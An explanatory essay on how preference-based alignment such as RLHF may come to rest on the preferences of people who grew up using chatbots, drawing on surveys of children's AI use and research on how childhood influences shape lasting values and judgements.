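# Aligning AI to human preferences when AI helps form them in childhood

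## How do people's preferences become the standard for AI, and where do children come in?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. Nobody has managed to write those goals and values down as a formula, so developers mostly use people's preferences as a substitute. They ask people which of several AI outputs they prefer, then train the system to produce more outputs like the ones people chose. This practice, called preference-based alignment, makes human preferences the alignment target, which is the standard an AI system has to meet and the one its developers judge it by.

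The practice assumes that people's preferences come from somewhere other than AI. That is a fair assumption for nearly all the adults who have supplied them so far, because they grew up before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. It will be less fair for today's children, many of whom use chatbots for homework help, advice and sometimes company while they are working out what they like and what they think matters. As adults, some of them will compare AI outputs for a living, far more will rate them as ordinary users, and most will be able to vote on the laws that govern AI. If AI helped form their preferences, developers will train and judge later systems by a standard that earlier systems influenced.

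### From a comparison to a trained system

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to predict the next words in a huge body of human writing. At that stage it reproduces whatever patterns the writing contains, including harmful ones. The main technique for turning it into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Coyne (2026) divides into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, human annotators rank several outputs by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. Second, where more than one annotator has judged the same output, developers combine the judgments, for instance by majority. Third, they use the rankings to build a reward model, which can score any output, including those no person has seen. Fourth, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, usually with a penalty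 that keeps the model close to its starting point (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the human rankings.

The reward model rests on a simple assumption about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give its general form, Boltzmann rationality: the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to the exponential of that option's expected utility, multiplied by a number for how consistently the person chooses. Set that number to one, take two outputs A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), and the assumption becomes

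P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point gap gives 73%, and a two-point gap gives 88%. In training, developers already have the choices, so they use the formula in reverse to find the scores that make those choices most probable.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the gap between the scores it gives two answers. Adding ten points to every score changes none of the predictions, so the scores don't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms. Lambert (2025) adds in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the answer people choose need not be correct, since it only has to beat the alternative. If 73% of raters prefer a reassuring reply to a blunt one today, and 88% do in twenty years, the gap would widen from one point to two, and the new reward model would fit its data exactly as well as the old one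 did. This would be true whether people had learned something in those twenty years or had merely grown up with reassuring chatbots.

Developers also continually need new comparisons. According to Lambert, preference data works best when raters judge outputs from the current family of models, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers repeatedly update the preference data and the reward models. If present methods last, the members of each new cohort (people born in the same period, who meet the same technology at the same age) will therefore grow up to join the pool of people whose choices supply the preference data.

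### Preferences and values

Here, a preference is a ranking of options that a person states or shows by choosing. A value is a lasting, general standard, such as fairness or achievement, by which a person ranks many options. RLHF collects preferences, but people disagree about whether it thereby captures values.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use "preference" more broadly than this, to cover four layers. From top to bottom, these are short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, which are the most persistent. The layers can conflict. For example, a sixteen-year-old with an essay due in the morning might want the finished essay, aim to pass the course, think of herself as someone who does her own work, and value achievement. If she had to choose between two AI replies at eleven at night, one containing the essay and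 the other asking what she thinks it should argue, her choice might reflect only the short-term want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and that a single score loses both the reasons and any conflict between values that the person could not settle on one scale. They criticise a set of assumptions they call preferentist, including the view that an AI system is aligned with a person if it maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences. They object that this view leaves it unclear what alignment means once the preferences change.

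If growing up with chatbots only makes people like bullet points and a cheerful tone, later systems will inherit those tastes and little harm will follow. It would be far more serious if growing up with chatbots changed how much a generation values honesty or independence. Yet both changes would reach the reward model in the same form, as a record of which output someone chose.

### Where else human judgement enters

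Preference data comes from users as well as paid raters. Chatbots let users give a reply a thumbs up or down, and ChatGPT has at times shown users two replies and asked them to pick one. Lambert notes that some companies use such choices to train the next model, while others use them only to compare models. Makers of image generators offer several pictures and train on the one the user selects. On the public website Arena, anyone can vote between two models' answers.

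People also put their judgements into written standards. Companies publish specifications of how their models should behave, and developers use rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer to one prompt. One rubric that Lambert reproduces, for a question about museum exhibits, requires five artifacts from different cultures and also asks for "engaging language that stimulates curiosity", which is someone's preference written as a rule. After training, evaluations help developers decide whether a system is an improvement. Law has a less direct influence. Estonian schools, for example, had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until a December 2025 amendment, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study of the country's school programme.

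Human raters may be becoming less important, because written principles and AI-generated feedback are partly replacing them. Lambert says that many teams new to RLHF leave out human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for this stage of training, involves no new human labelling. It takes prompts from a public set of preference comparisons, leaves the verdicts out of the training, and uses an existing open reward model to generate every reward. For mathematics and code, developers can often check the answer automatically, so they don't need preferences there.

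Only that last case takes human preferences out of the standard. A ready-made reward model is still based on comparisons that somebody gathered earlier. A language model acting as judge may have its own biases, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, and developers have usually put it through preference training too. People write the principles, or at least approve them, and in 2045 some of those people will be adults who were nine in 2026. Developers also use human raters to check the AI judges. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority verdict of four AI judges favoured the newly trained model in 63.3% of comparisons and its predecessor in 13.3%. The human majority favoured the new model in 50.7% and its predecessor in 8.7%, with many more ties. The check was small and the raters were not experts, but the researchers still used human preference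 to test the AI verdicts.

The sceptic is right about the amount of labelling but mostly wrong about the standard. The trend does affect whose preferences count, and how soon. If a small staff writes the principles and a model applies them, a cohort's upbringing influences the AI through that staff, and through users and voters, instead of through thousands of raters. Reusing old preference data for years would also delay the effect. Outsiders can't easily tell how far the shift has gone, and Lambert says the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

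The reason for consulting raters also matters, and Coyne distinguishes three. First, raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. The designers can then overrule them, so the designers' upbringing matters more than the raters'. Second, raters may supply evidence, either about facts or about what the community believes. Third, as a representative sample of the public, they may have some authority to settle how the system should behave. If raters are evidence about facts, AI influence on them is a possible source of error, which designers could try to correct. Correction is much harder to justify if raters report what the community believes, or if they have authority because they represent it, which is the most democratic reason for using them. This is because, in both cases, a change in the population's preferences changes what the raters are there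 to convey.

### The feedback loop

The circularity has four steps.

1. A child uses AI systems.
2. The child forms some preferences partly under their influence.
3. As an adult, the same person supplies judgements: ratings, choices, written principles, votes.
4. Developers and regulators use those judgements to train or assess later AI systems.

A child who is nine in 2026 turns 18 in 2035, and one who is thirteen turns 18 in 2031. The chatbot that a nine-year-old uses today will almost certainly be out of service by 2035. The loop therefore runs through a succession of systems rather than one model training itself. The people who grow up using earlier systems connect them to later ones, as do any data and reward models that developers carry over.

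The evidence for the four steps is uneven. Surveys have measured children's use of AI directly, and developers routinely train AI on adult judgements. Researchers have begun to test whether AI changes what people judge to be right or important, but no experiment has run long enough to follow a nine-year-old into adulthood. The first people who grew up with AI are only now becoming adults whose judgements could be used in training. Someone who was fourteen when ChatGPT came out is now about eighteen. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes McKenzie Craig, a seventeen-year-old in Massachusetts who has used chatbots since eighth grade and will soon be old enough to join any pool of adult raters. Nobody has yet observed the whole cycle, from a childhood with AI to a later system trained on the resulting preferences.

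A company that trains on its users' conversations and ratings may already be collecting children's preferences before they grow up. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but younger children also use them. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) reports that 71% of 1,204 American children surveyed, aged 9 to 17, knew that chatbots might use what people tell them to train or improve the AI. How much children's data enters training depends on each company's practice and on the rules for products that minors use. Estonia ruled out training on children's data from its school application.

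### How many children use AI, and for what

The most recent American figures come from a second survey, a nationally representative sample of 1,211 young people aged 9 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) published the main results in October. It found that 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion (a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner). Among teenagers, 47% used one at least weekly, compared with 26% of 9- to 12-year-olds. Those who had used AI the day before the survey had spent about an hour with it.

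Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen medium in the survey. Just 4% named ChatGPT as the platform they could not live without, whereas 66% of the younger group named YouTube. The institute suggests that children may treat AI as a tool, like a search engine or a word processor, and that teenagers may also feel ambivalent about using it. These findings are evidence against the idea that children love chatbots, but weaker evidence against the idea that chatbots influence them, since a pupil can also pick up a standard from a dull textbook.

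Figures from Europe are broadly similar, although the surveys differ in ages and wording. EU Kids Online (2026), a survey of 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries, found that about two-thirds regularly use AI tools, mostly for educational and practical purposes. In the United Kingdom, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 use AI.

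Separating children's use of AI into tutoring, advice and companionship gives a better idea of which preferences it might affect than total use does. The March 2026 Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 children covered all three. In the table, the age columns give the share of AI users who have ever used AI for each purpose, and the last column gives the share of all children who would turn to a chatbot before any person.

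| Purpose | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 | Would ask a chatbot first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with schoolwork | 74% | 91% | 94% | 23% |
| Advice about health or body | 42% | 60% | 75% | 12% |
| Advice on decisions about the future | 36% | 54% | 64% | 5% |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 29% | 39% | 48% | 5% |

**Tutoring** reaches the most children, and it plausibly influences their standards of quality, such as what a clear explanation sounds like or when an essay is finished. Craig told NPR that she runs her essays through Grammarly or ChatGPT to have them "graded, so to speak", and then edits accordingly. A student who learns what good writing is this way and later compares AI-written texts for a developer would be applying a standard that came partly from AI. Nobody has shown that this happens on any scale, but of the three routes, tutoring leads most directly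 back into training.

Governments are now helping to bring AI tutors to students. Singer (2026) reported in The New York Times that Elon Musk's company xAI had announced a tutoring system, based on its chatbot Grok, for more than a million students in El Salvador. The British government has picked six companies to develop AI tutoring tools for schools, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026). It plans to offer such tools to disadvantaged students, although researchers in Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) warn that evidence for the tools is lacking.

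Estonia has gone furthest in trying to control what the tutor teaches. Its programme covers all 154 upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students, and the official plan described in Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) was to add another 38,000 in 2026. OpenAI and the University of Tartu helped build the programme's application on top of ChatGPT. When a student requests an essay about Greek gods, the application first asks what the essay is for. Its makers test it against 19 criteria from educational psychologists, so the standard is an expert view of good tutoring rather than students' preferences. By March 2026, though, only 7,700 students had activated accounts. Just under half of them, or less than a fifth of the students in the programme, used the application each week. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial tools for schoolwork, Apolitical reports.

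**Advice** bears more directly on values, because a person who asks what to do with her life is partly asking what should matter. The answer can affect which options she considers and how she weighs them. In the American survey, nearly two-thirds of AI users aged 16 and 17 have asked AI for advice about decisions on their future, yet 75% of all the children surveyed would take such a question to a trusted adult first. On health, 27% of daily users would go to a chatbot before any person, compared with 12% of children overall. These figures don't show whether daily use leads children to trust chatbots or the reverse.

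**Companionship** attracts the most concern of these routes and is the hardest to measure. The Lisbon Council's *Youth self report vs parental estimates of AI use* (2026) puts it at 5% among young people in the European Union (their parents guessed 20%). Ofcom found that 11% of British children had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". In the United States, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that about a third of teenagers had used companions for social interaction or relationships, a category that includes practising conversations. A survey of 5,500 students described by NPR found that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for companionship or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions. One of NPR's interviewees asked ChatGPT before a chemistry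 test whether everything would be all right, which is quite different from having an artificial friend. Such use is also more common among lonely users. In the March survey, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of the others.

For the youngest children, the companion may be a toy. *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti* (Raicu, December 2025) cites a consumer group's finding that companies market AI toys for ages 3 to 12 but build them largely on the same language models as adult chatbots. A search on Amazon returned more than 1,000 such products, though that doesn't show how many children own one. When NBC News reporters asked one inexpensive plush toy whether Taiwan is a country, it repeatedly lowered its voice and said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

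## How lasting are the values people form while growing up?

A chatbot's influence on a nine-year-old will affect the judgements she supplies as an adult only if it lasts at least nine years. Nobody can measure that yet for AI, but researchers have studied other influences on children, such as gaining a mentor, using a textbook the government had rewritten, or growing up in a recession. Their studies give a rough idea of how large such influences are and how quickly they fade.

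### How children acquire preferences

Children learn a great deal by copying other people, and even before they start school they feel pressure to agree with a group. In 2011 the psychologists Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello put four-year-olds in groups of four and arranged for three of them to give the same answer, which looked wrong to the fourth. The fourth child often repeated it. A follow-up experiment found that children changed only what they said in front of the others and kept their own judgement of what they saw. A child can therefore conform without changing her preferences, and this may also be true when she conforms to a robot. Copying probably affects a child more deeply when she also adopts the beliefs or feelings behind the behaviour, as she might with an adult she is attached to. Peers gain influence later, in adolescence, which Kanwal and Tran's research review describes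 as a time of heightened sensitivity to rewards and to other young people, when social approval and novelty matter more.

A child can also come to like something because she chose it. After picking one of two options, people often rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. This happens most when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain, according to Kanwal and Tran, and children have many such preferences. The classic experiments probably overstated the effect, though. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that a choice is also evidence of what the person already liked. If a girl gives two posters the same rating and then picks the blue one, she may have liked it slightly more from the start, and a second rating could show this even if choosing changed nothing.

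Relationships with adults and formal instruction work over months or years. They are also easier to study on a realistic scale, because programmes and governments sometimes provide them to only some children.

### A year with a mentor

*The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2018 working paper; published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2020) describes a randomised trial with 590 families in Bonn and Cologne. The children were about eight years old, and their families had a low income, a single parent, or no parent with the qualifications to enter university. The researchers picked 212 families at random and passed their addresses to Balu und Du ("Baloo and You"), a programme that pairs a primary-school child with a volunteer, usually a university student, for up to a year. The pairs typically spent one afternoon a week together, cooking, visiting a zoo or talking.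 On average they met about 23 times, for a total of about 92 hours.

The researchers measured prosociality, which here means a disposition to help and trust others, in three ways. The children divided tokens, which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and a child they didn't know, they said how much they trusted other people, and their mothers rated how considerate and helpful they were. After the year, children in the mentoring group scored 27.3% of a standard deviation higher than the control group on the combined measure. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average mentored child would be ahead of about 61% of the control group. That is a modest shift for one child, but it was enough to close the gap between these children and those from better-off families, which had been 22.6% of a standard deviation.

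Only 74% of the selected children got a mentor. If the offer did nothing for the rest, the average effect of having a mentor was closer to 37% of a standard deviation. The interviewers did not know which children were in which group, and the mentors did not know what the researchers would measure, so coaching is an unlikely explanation. The effect was less uniform than the headline figure implies. It was clear for sharing, borderline for trust, and too small to distinguish from chance in the mothers' ratings.

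The difference between the groups was still there two years after the programme ended, when the children were about eleven. This makes the trial unusually good evidence that a relationship outside the family can change a young child's social preferences for more than a few weeks. A follow-up at that age can't show whether the change lasts through adolescence.

Kosse and colleagues attribute roughly 40% of the effect to contact with a highly prosocial role model and another 20% to more intense social interaction. This breakdown is less certain than the overall result, because the researchers randomised who was offered a mentor, not the mentor's character or the amount of interaction. If it is roughly right, it affects how far the result applies to AI companions. A child who spends an hour a day with a chatbot passes 92 hours in about three months, so the amount of contact is easy to match.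 But unlike the mentors, who gave up their free afternoons, a chatbot gives up nothing when it is kind, so it may be a poor model of generosity even if it is a good model of politeness.

### A new politics textbook

Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government introduced a new politics curriculum for senior high schools, with the stated aim of shaping students' views. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University to find out whether it had worked. Provinces had adopted the curriculum in different years, and each had switched all at once, so students who entered high school one year apart could have studied entirely different textbooks. The researchers modelled each student's attitude as

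attitude = cohort effect + province effect + β × (1 if the student had the new textbook, otherwise 0) + individual variation

The cohort effect accounts for nationwide differences between students of different years, and the province effect accounts for lasting differences between provinces, such as Beijing and Yunnan. β then measures the jump that occurs in a province when its textbook changes. The method would fail if something else had changed in the same provinces for the same cohorts. Cantoni and colleagues checked school spending, changes of provincial leadership and existing trends, and none of them explained the results.

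Students with the new textbook trusted government officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, all of which the government wanted. These differences were about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the textbook seems to have changed specific political attitudes rather than making students more trusting in general or more eager to please.

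Another measure of the effect's size is the persuasion rate, which is the effect divided by the share of students who would not otherwise have held the intended view. The median rate was 8%. If 60% of students would have lacked a view, that rate means about five in every hundred students adopted it because of the textbook. Cantoni and colleagues compare the median rate with estimates of 3% to 8% for the American television channel Fox News.

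The government had also hoped to strengthen a national identity that includes China's ethnic minorities and to raise concern for the environment. The effects on identity were too small to distinguish from zero, and concern for the environment fell slightly, perhaps because students thought environmental protection slowed growth. Students' political behaviour hardly changed, although they had few opportunities for it. But they invested less in stocks and bonds, in line with their greater scepticism about markets.

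The study gives little evidence of how long the effect lasts. In the provinces where the researchers could compare the two textbooks, the first students to use the new one had left school less than three years before the survey, although the effect was no weaker among them than among more recent leavers. The students were also an elite group with access to other sources of information, at a university known for liberal views, so they may have been harder to persuade than most. It is still striking that three years of a compulsory course, which a state wrote to shape students' views and backed with examinations, moved attitudes by no more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

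### Are some years more impressionable than others?

The German children were about eight and the Chinese students were between fifteen and eighteen. Theories differ on which of these ages matters more. *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2024) describes three hypotheses. The impressionable-years hypothesis is that people form their core attitudes and values mostly in early adulthood, usually defined as ages 18 to 25, and change little afterwards. The increasing-persistence hypothesis is that people gradually become less malleable from youth onwards. The lifelong-openness hypothesis is that they stay malleable throughout life.

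Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin published the best-known test in 1989. They used two American election surveys, one of 1,132 adults in the 1950s and one of 1,320 in the 1970s, each of which questioned the same people three times over four years. Political attitudes changed most among people aged 18 to 25 and were much less changeable immediately after that age. The result is suggestive, but Giuliano and Spilimbergo list several weaknesses. The age groups were small, the analysis could not separate the effect of being young from that of belonging to a particular cohort, and nobody in the surveys was under 18. The test therefore can't show whether attitudes are more open to change at 20 than at 12, which is the comparison that matters most for children and AI.

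Young adults may change their minds more than older adults simply because more happens to them, as they leave home, meet new people and start work. *Opening "Openness to Change"* addresses this by looking at reactions to the Watergate scandal, which Americans of all ages lived through at once. Young adults still reacted more strongly, which supports the view that they give more weight to new information.

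A different model explains the same pattern without assuming that any period of life is special. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel proposed that people judge financial risk from the returns they have seen in their own lifetimes, giving the most weight to recent years. In the version that Giuliano and Spilimbergo describe, the weight falls in a straight line from the latest year to zero at the year of birth. The latest year has a weight of 2 divided by the person's age, which is 10% at age 20 and about 3% at age 60. Young people react more to a new event because they have less earlier experience to weigh it against.

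The model also predicts how the influence of an early experience fades. The year a person was nine has a weight of about 20% when she is ten, just under 5% when she is twenty and around 1% when she is forty. Later experience keeps reducing this weight but never brings it to zero. If preferences in general worked like this, childhood use of AI would matter less and less to an adult unless she kept using similar systems, and then most of the influence would come from the later use.

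Malmendier and Nagel think their results reflect beliefs about future returns more than a changed taste for risk. Surveys usually can't separate the two, and neither can a reward model. An adult who prefers an AI's cautious advice might value caution more than her parents did, or she might believe the world is more dangerous than they did.

### Growing up in a recession

In January 2023, the Review of Economic Studies retracted *Growing Up in a Recession*, a 2014 article by Giuliano and Spilimbergo that had for some years been the standard example of how youth shapes values. The article reported that people who had lived through a recession when young were more likely to think that success depends on luck, to support redistribution and to vote for the left. A new analysis of very similar data did not support these results, and the journal's notice, *Retraction of: Growing up in a Recession*,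 gives a coding error as the likely cause.

Giuliano and Spilimbergo then repeated the study with data from more years and more countries. They compared people from the same cohort who lived in different American regions at sixteen, to separate the effect of a local recession from everything else the cohort went through. They again found that the impressionable years matter most, but people who grew up in a recession appeared more likely to vote for the right and less supportive of redistribution, the reverse of the earlier result.

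Others disagree even about that. Bietenbeck and Thiemann (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of growing up in a recession on attitudes towards redistribution*, reanalysed the same two main surveys and, like the retracted article, found more support for redistribution among people who grew up in a recession. They found the same in a further international survey, although their results for other outcomes were less clear. Research summarised by Columbia Business School may partly explain the conflicting results. It found that people who entered adulthood in hard times favour helping the poor, but mainly those in their own group, and are more hostile to immigrants for the rest of their lives.

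The claim about timing is better supported than the claim about direction, because some of its evidence comes from other study designs. Giuliano and Spilimbergo's review covers a study of Israeli kibbutzim, socialist farming communities, some of which suffered much more than others in a financial crisis between 1989 and 1996. Members of the worse-hit kibbutzim moved to the political right at every age, but the shift lasted only among younger cohorts. *Recession experiences during early adulthood shape prosocial attitudes later in life* (Bietenbeck, Sunde and Thiemann, 2025) associates a recession in early adulthood with lower prosociality among some 64,000 people in 74 countries. Epidemics also seem to have lasting effects. People with the greatest exposure to them in their impressionable years are about 11 percentage points less likely to trust scientists than people with none.

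These are associations over decades, during which much else can happen. Still, they suggest that a large shared experience in the late teens or early twenties can affect attitudes for much of adult life. It would also be hard to tell afterwards how growing up with AI had affected a generation. Economists with fifty years of survey data still disagree about whether recessions push young people left or right, even though they know when and where the recessions took place.

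### Change by generational replacement

If the values people form while growing up last, a society's values can change as younger cohorts replace older ones, even if no adult changes her mind. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart built a theory of value change on this idea. He argued that people's core values reflect the conditions of their early lives. Those who grow up with economic security tend to put more weight on freedom and self-expression, while those who grow up with scarcity tend to put more on order and material safety.

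A population's values change slowly when the change comes only from new cohorts replacing older ones. Suppose 40% of today's adults rank independence above obedience, and 60% of every new cohort does. If adult life lasts sixty years and cohorts are of equal size, new cohorts will make up a quarter of adults after fifteen years, and the overall share will have risen only to 45%. It will reach 50% after thirty years. Preference data could change much faster if developers recruited mostly young raters, since the new cohorts might then supply most of the comparisons within a decade.

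Cohort effects are hard to prove, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year. If young people in one survey are more liberal than old people, they may stay liberal, or they may become conservative with age as their parents did. Surveys over many years help, but resolving the ambiguity always requires a further assumption. Evidence from different countries is also mixed. In Britain, James Tilley found in 2002 that people who came of age in the 1920s, 1950s and 1980s, when the Conservative Party was dominant, supported it more strongly than others did. In Algeria, most generations showed little lasting effect of the circumstances of their youth.

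Adults also change their values after their formative years. Macmillan Learning's *Young Adults' Social-Political Beliefs Differ From Those of Their Elders* notes that over the past half century most Americans, whatever their age, have become more accepting of same-sex marriage, so the change cannot be explained only by younger generations replacing older ones. The article also says that attitudes usually change more between 15 and 25 than between 55 and 65. Older people change less on most questions, but a strong enough shift in the surrounding culture still changes their views. People also give more priority to close relationships and emotional balance as they grow older, and some evidence suggests they become easier to persuade again late in life, after being harder to persuade in middle age.

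This weakens the idea that childhood fixes what members of a cohort will want as adults. But it doesn't make AI's influence less concerning, because adults who remain open to change will be using AI too.

### Twins and the influence of the home

The strongest evidence against lasting effects of upbringing comes from twins. Identical twins share practically all their genes and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, while both kinds usually grow up in one home. In the simplest model, A is the share of the differences between people that comes from genes and C is the share that comes from the environment the twins have in common. The correlations between twins are then

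identical twins: A + C

fraternal twins: A/2 + C

If identical twins correlate at 0.6 on some attitude and fraternal twins at 0.4, the estimated share of variation due to genes (A) is 0.4 and the share due to the twins' shared environment (C) is 0.2. The remaining 0.4 comes from experiences the twins did not share and measurement error.

Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled fifty years of such studies in 2015. Across 17,804 traits, genes accounted for 49% of the variation on average and the shared environment for 17%. Most of the traits were medical or psychological, so these averages are only a loose guide to values. In 2009, Peter Hatemi and colleagues studied how these shares change with age for political attitudes. Between ages 9 and 17, the shared environment mattered a good deal and they detected no genetic influence. In the early twenties, among people who had left their parents'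 home, genes accounted for a sizeable share of the differences and the shared environment for much less.

A teenager's politics may resemble her parents' while she lives with them, then reflect her own temperament more after she leaves. Preferences that a child picks up from a chatbot might change in the same way. For example, a boy who likes the chatbot's upbeat manner at twelve may find it tiresome at twenty-two.

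But twin studies explain differences between people in a given population, and an influence that affects everyone equally creates no differences. If one chatbot made every child in a country slightly more individualistic, the average would rise and C would stay the same. Similarly, genes explain most of the differences in height within a generation, yet better nutrition has made whole generations taller. A chatbot that adapted to each twin separately would not show up in C either, because its effects would be attributed to experiences the twins did not share. Critics have also long disputed the model's assumption that identical twins are not treated more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

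The twin evidence is therefore mostly about differences between homes. A parent's ban on chatbots may make little difference to their children's values at thirty. Twin studies were not designed to show whether changing what nearly all children use would alter the values of the whole cohort. The mentoring trial does not contradict the twin evidence, because it introduced an adult whom the children would not otherwise have met.

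### Which influences could last into adulthood?

Preferences that start out weak, such as tastes in style and tone or judgements about unfamiliar things, seem the easiest to change. They are probably also the easiest to change back, although there is little long-term evidence either way. A sustained relationship at ages seven to nine can change social dispositions such as generosity, and the effect can last at least until eleven. Teaching at ages fifteen to eighteen can change specific political attitudes, and the change can last two to three years after school. A person's sense of identity seems more resistant, judging from the Chinese students, and so do attitudes where the lesson conflicts with something else students care about.

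Broad values are the hardest case. They may form throughout the period from childhood to the mid-twenties, and the later years may have the more lasting effect, but the evidence for this comes from survey associations rather than experiments. No study described here experimentally changed children's values in primary school and then followed them into adulthood.

This makes today's older teenagers more important to the feedback loop than nine-year-olds, at least for the next decade. An influence on a nine-year-old has to last through adolescence, a new set of friends and probably several generations of AI systems before it can affect her adult ratings. A seventeen-year-old can become a rater next year, and she is at or near the age when attitudes seem to settle. Even an effect that lasted only as long as the Chinese textbook's would reach the training data.

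## Do AI systems change what children and adults judge to be right or important?

Studying a new politics textbook for three years shifted Chinese students' attitudes by at most a fifth of a standard deviation. In recent experiments, adults' views shifted three or four times as much after one session discussing moral dilemmas with a chatbot. The results are not directly comparable, because the students answered general questions months or years after their lessons, while the adults answered the same questions they had just discussed.

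A person's answers may change for several reasons after she talks to a machine. She may agree with it publicly but privately keep her own view (public compliance). The conversation may bring certain considerations to mind for a few minutes, after which her judgments return to what they were (temporary priming). Or she may change her mind and still judge differently weeks later, on new questions and with no machine present (lasting change).

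### Robots and a talking doll

The best-known experiments with children predate ChatGPT by several years. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in 1951. In Asch's test, participants say aloud which of three lines is as long as a reference line, after several other people have answered. The right answer is obvious, but the others are secretly working for the experimenter, and on two-thirds of the trials they all give the same wrong answer. Asch's participants, all male college students, went along with them on about a third of those trials.

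Vollmer and colleagues replaced the accomplices with three small humanoid robots. They first tested 60 adults, 20 answering alone, 20 after human accomplices and 20 after the robots. Wrong answers from the human accomplices made adults less accurate, but wrong answers from the robots had no detectable effect. The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, 21 answering alone and 22 after the robots. Children with the robots made more errors than children alone, but only on the trials where the robots were wrong, so the novelty of the robots had not simply distracted them. On those trials, 74% of their errors matched the robots' answer. Random errors would have matched about half the time, since each trial had two wrong lines.

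The experiment had no group of children who answered after other children, because children are hard to train as convincing accomplices. It therefore can't show whether robots influence a child more or less than classmates do. The samples were also small. Software controlled the robots' answers, and an adult experimenter ran the session, so the children may have been deferring to the adult. They also answered aloud, and adults in Asch's test resist the group more when they write their answers privately. The four-year-olds in Haun and Tomasello's study conformed only in front of others. The result is good evidence that robots can put social pressure on children, but the children may have gone along in public without changing their minds.

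Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018), in *My Doll Says It's OK*, tested whether a talking doll or an adult could change children's moral judgements. They asked 40 children aged 4 to 10 whether five acts were "OK" or "not OK". Two of the acts, teasing and hitting another child, were moral wrongs, and three broke conventions, such as wearing a costume to daycare. Then 12 of the children played noughts and crosses with the doll and 14 played with an adult. These children heard the doll or adult call each act OK before they answered a second time. The other 14 children had no partner.

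Children with the doll changed more answers from "not OK" to "OK" than children without a partner. The difference was statistically significant for the moral questions but not for the conventions, the reverse of the pattern with the adult. The doll failed at a harder task, in which a researcher gave each of 31 children a box and asked them not to look inside for five minutes. The partner, if there was one, urged them once a minute to open it. Eight children opened the box early, six of them with the adult. The children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average.

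The moral result is fragile. Its p-value was 0.033, not far below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers made several such comparisons with only a dozen children in the doll group. They also suspect that some children were testing how the doll would react. Others treated it like a younger child who needed correcting, including a boy who moved the box out of its reach and told it off. Again there was no child partner for comparison, because the researchers thought it unethical to train a child for the role.

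The machines in both experiments had prepared lines and could not answer a child's objection. In a more recent study, *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 Swedish students aged about 16 solved a geometry problem with a robot that could argue with them. The robot still used a script, and an experimenter in the room chose its lines without the students' knowledge. All the students produced evidence for the correct solution, but the robot maintained that one angle was four times another when it was twice as large. Three students accepted this at once, eleven gave in after a debate, and eight continued to disagree.

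This suggests that arguing a point is much more effective than just asserting it, although persistence alone might have worked as well. The study had no human partner for comparison, and all the students came from one class. They also gave their final answer directly to the robot, so some may have agreed just to end the argument. Getting an angle wrong is also not a change in values. González-Oliveras and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for later research, that frequent users of conversational AI may resist less.

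### Which machines do children trust?

Children are selective about when they believe machines. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant* (Li and Yow, 2024), a robot or an adult named familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, for 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5, and then named unfamiliar ones. Children accepted the new names from an accurate robot about as readily as from an accurate adult. Younger children were more willing to trust an inaccurate adult than an inaccurate robot. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) reports a similar change with age. Three-year-olds hesitated to choose a competent robot over an incompetent human, whereas five-year-olds chose based on accuracy.

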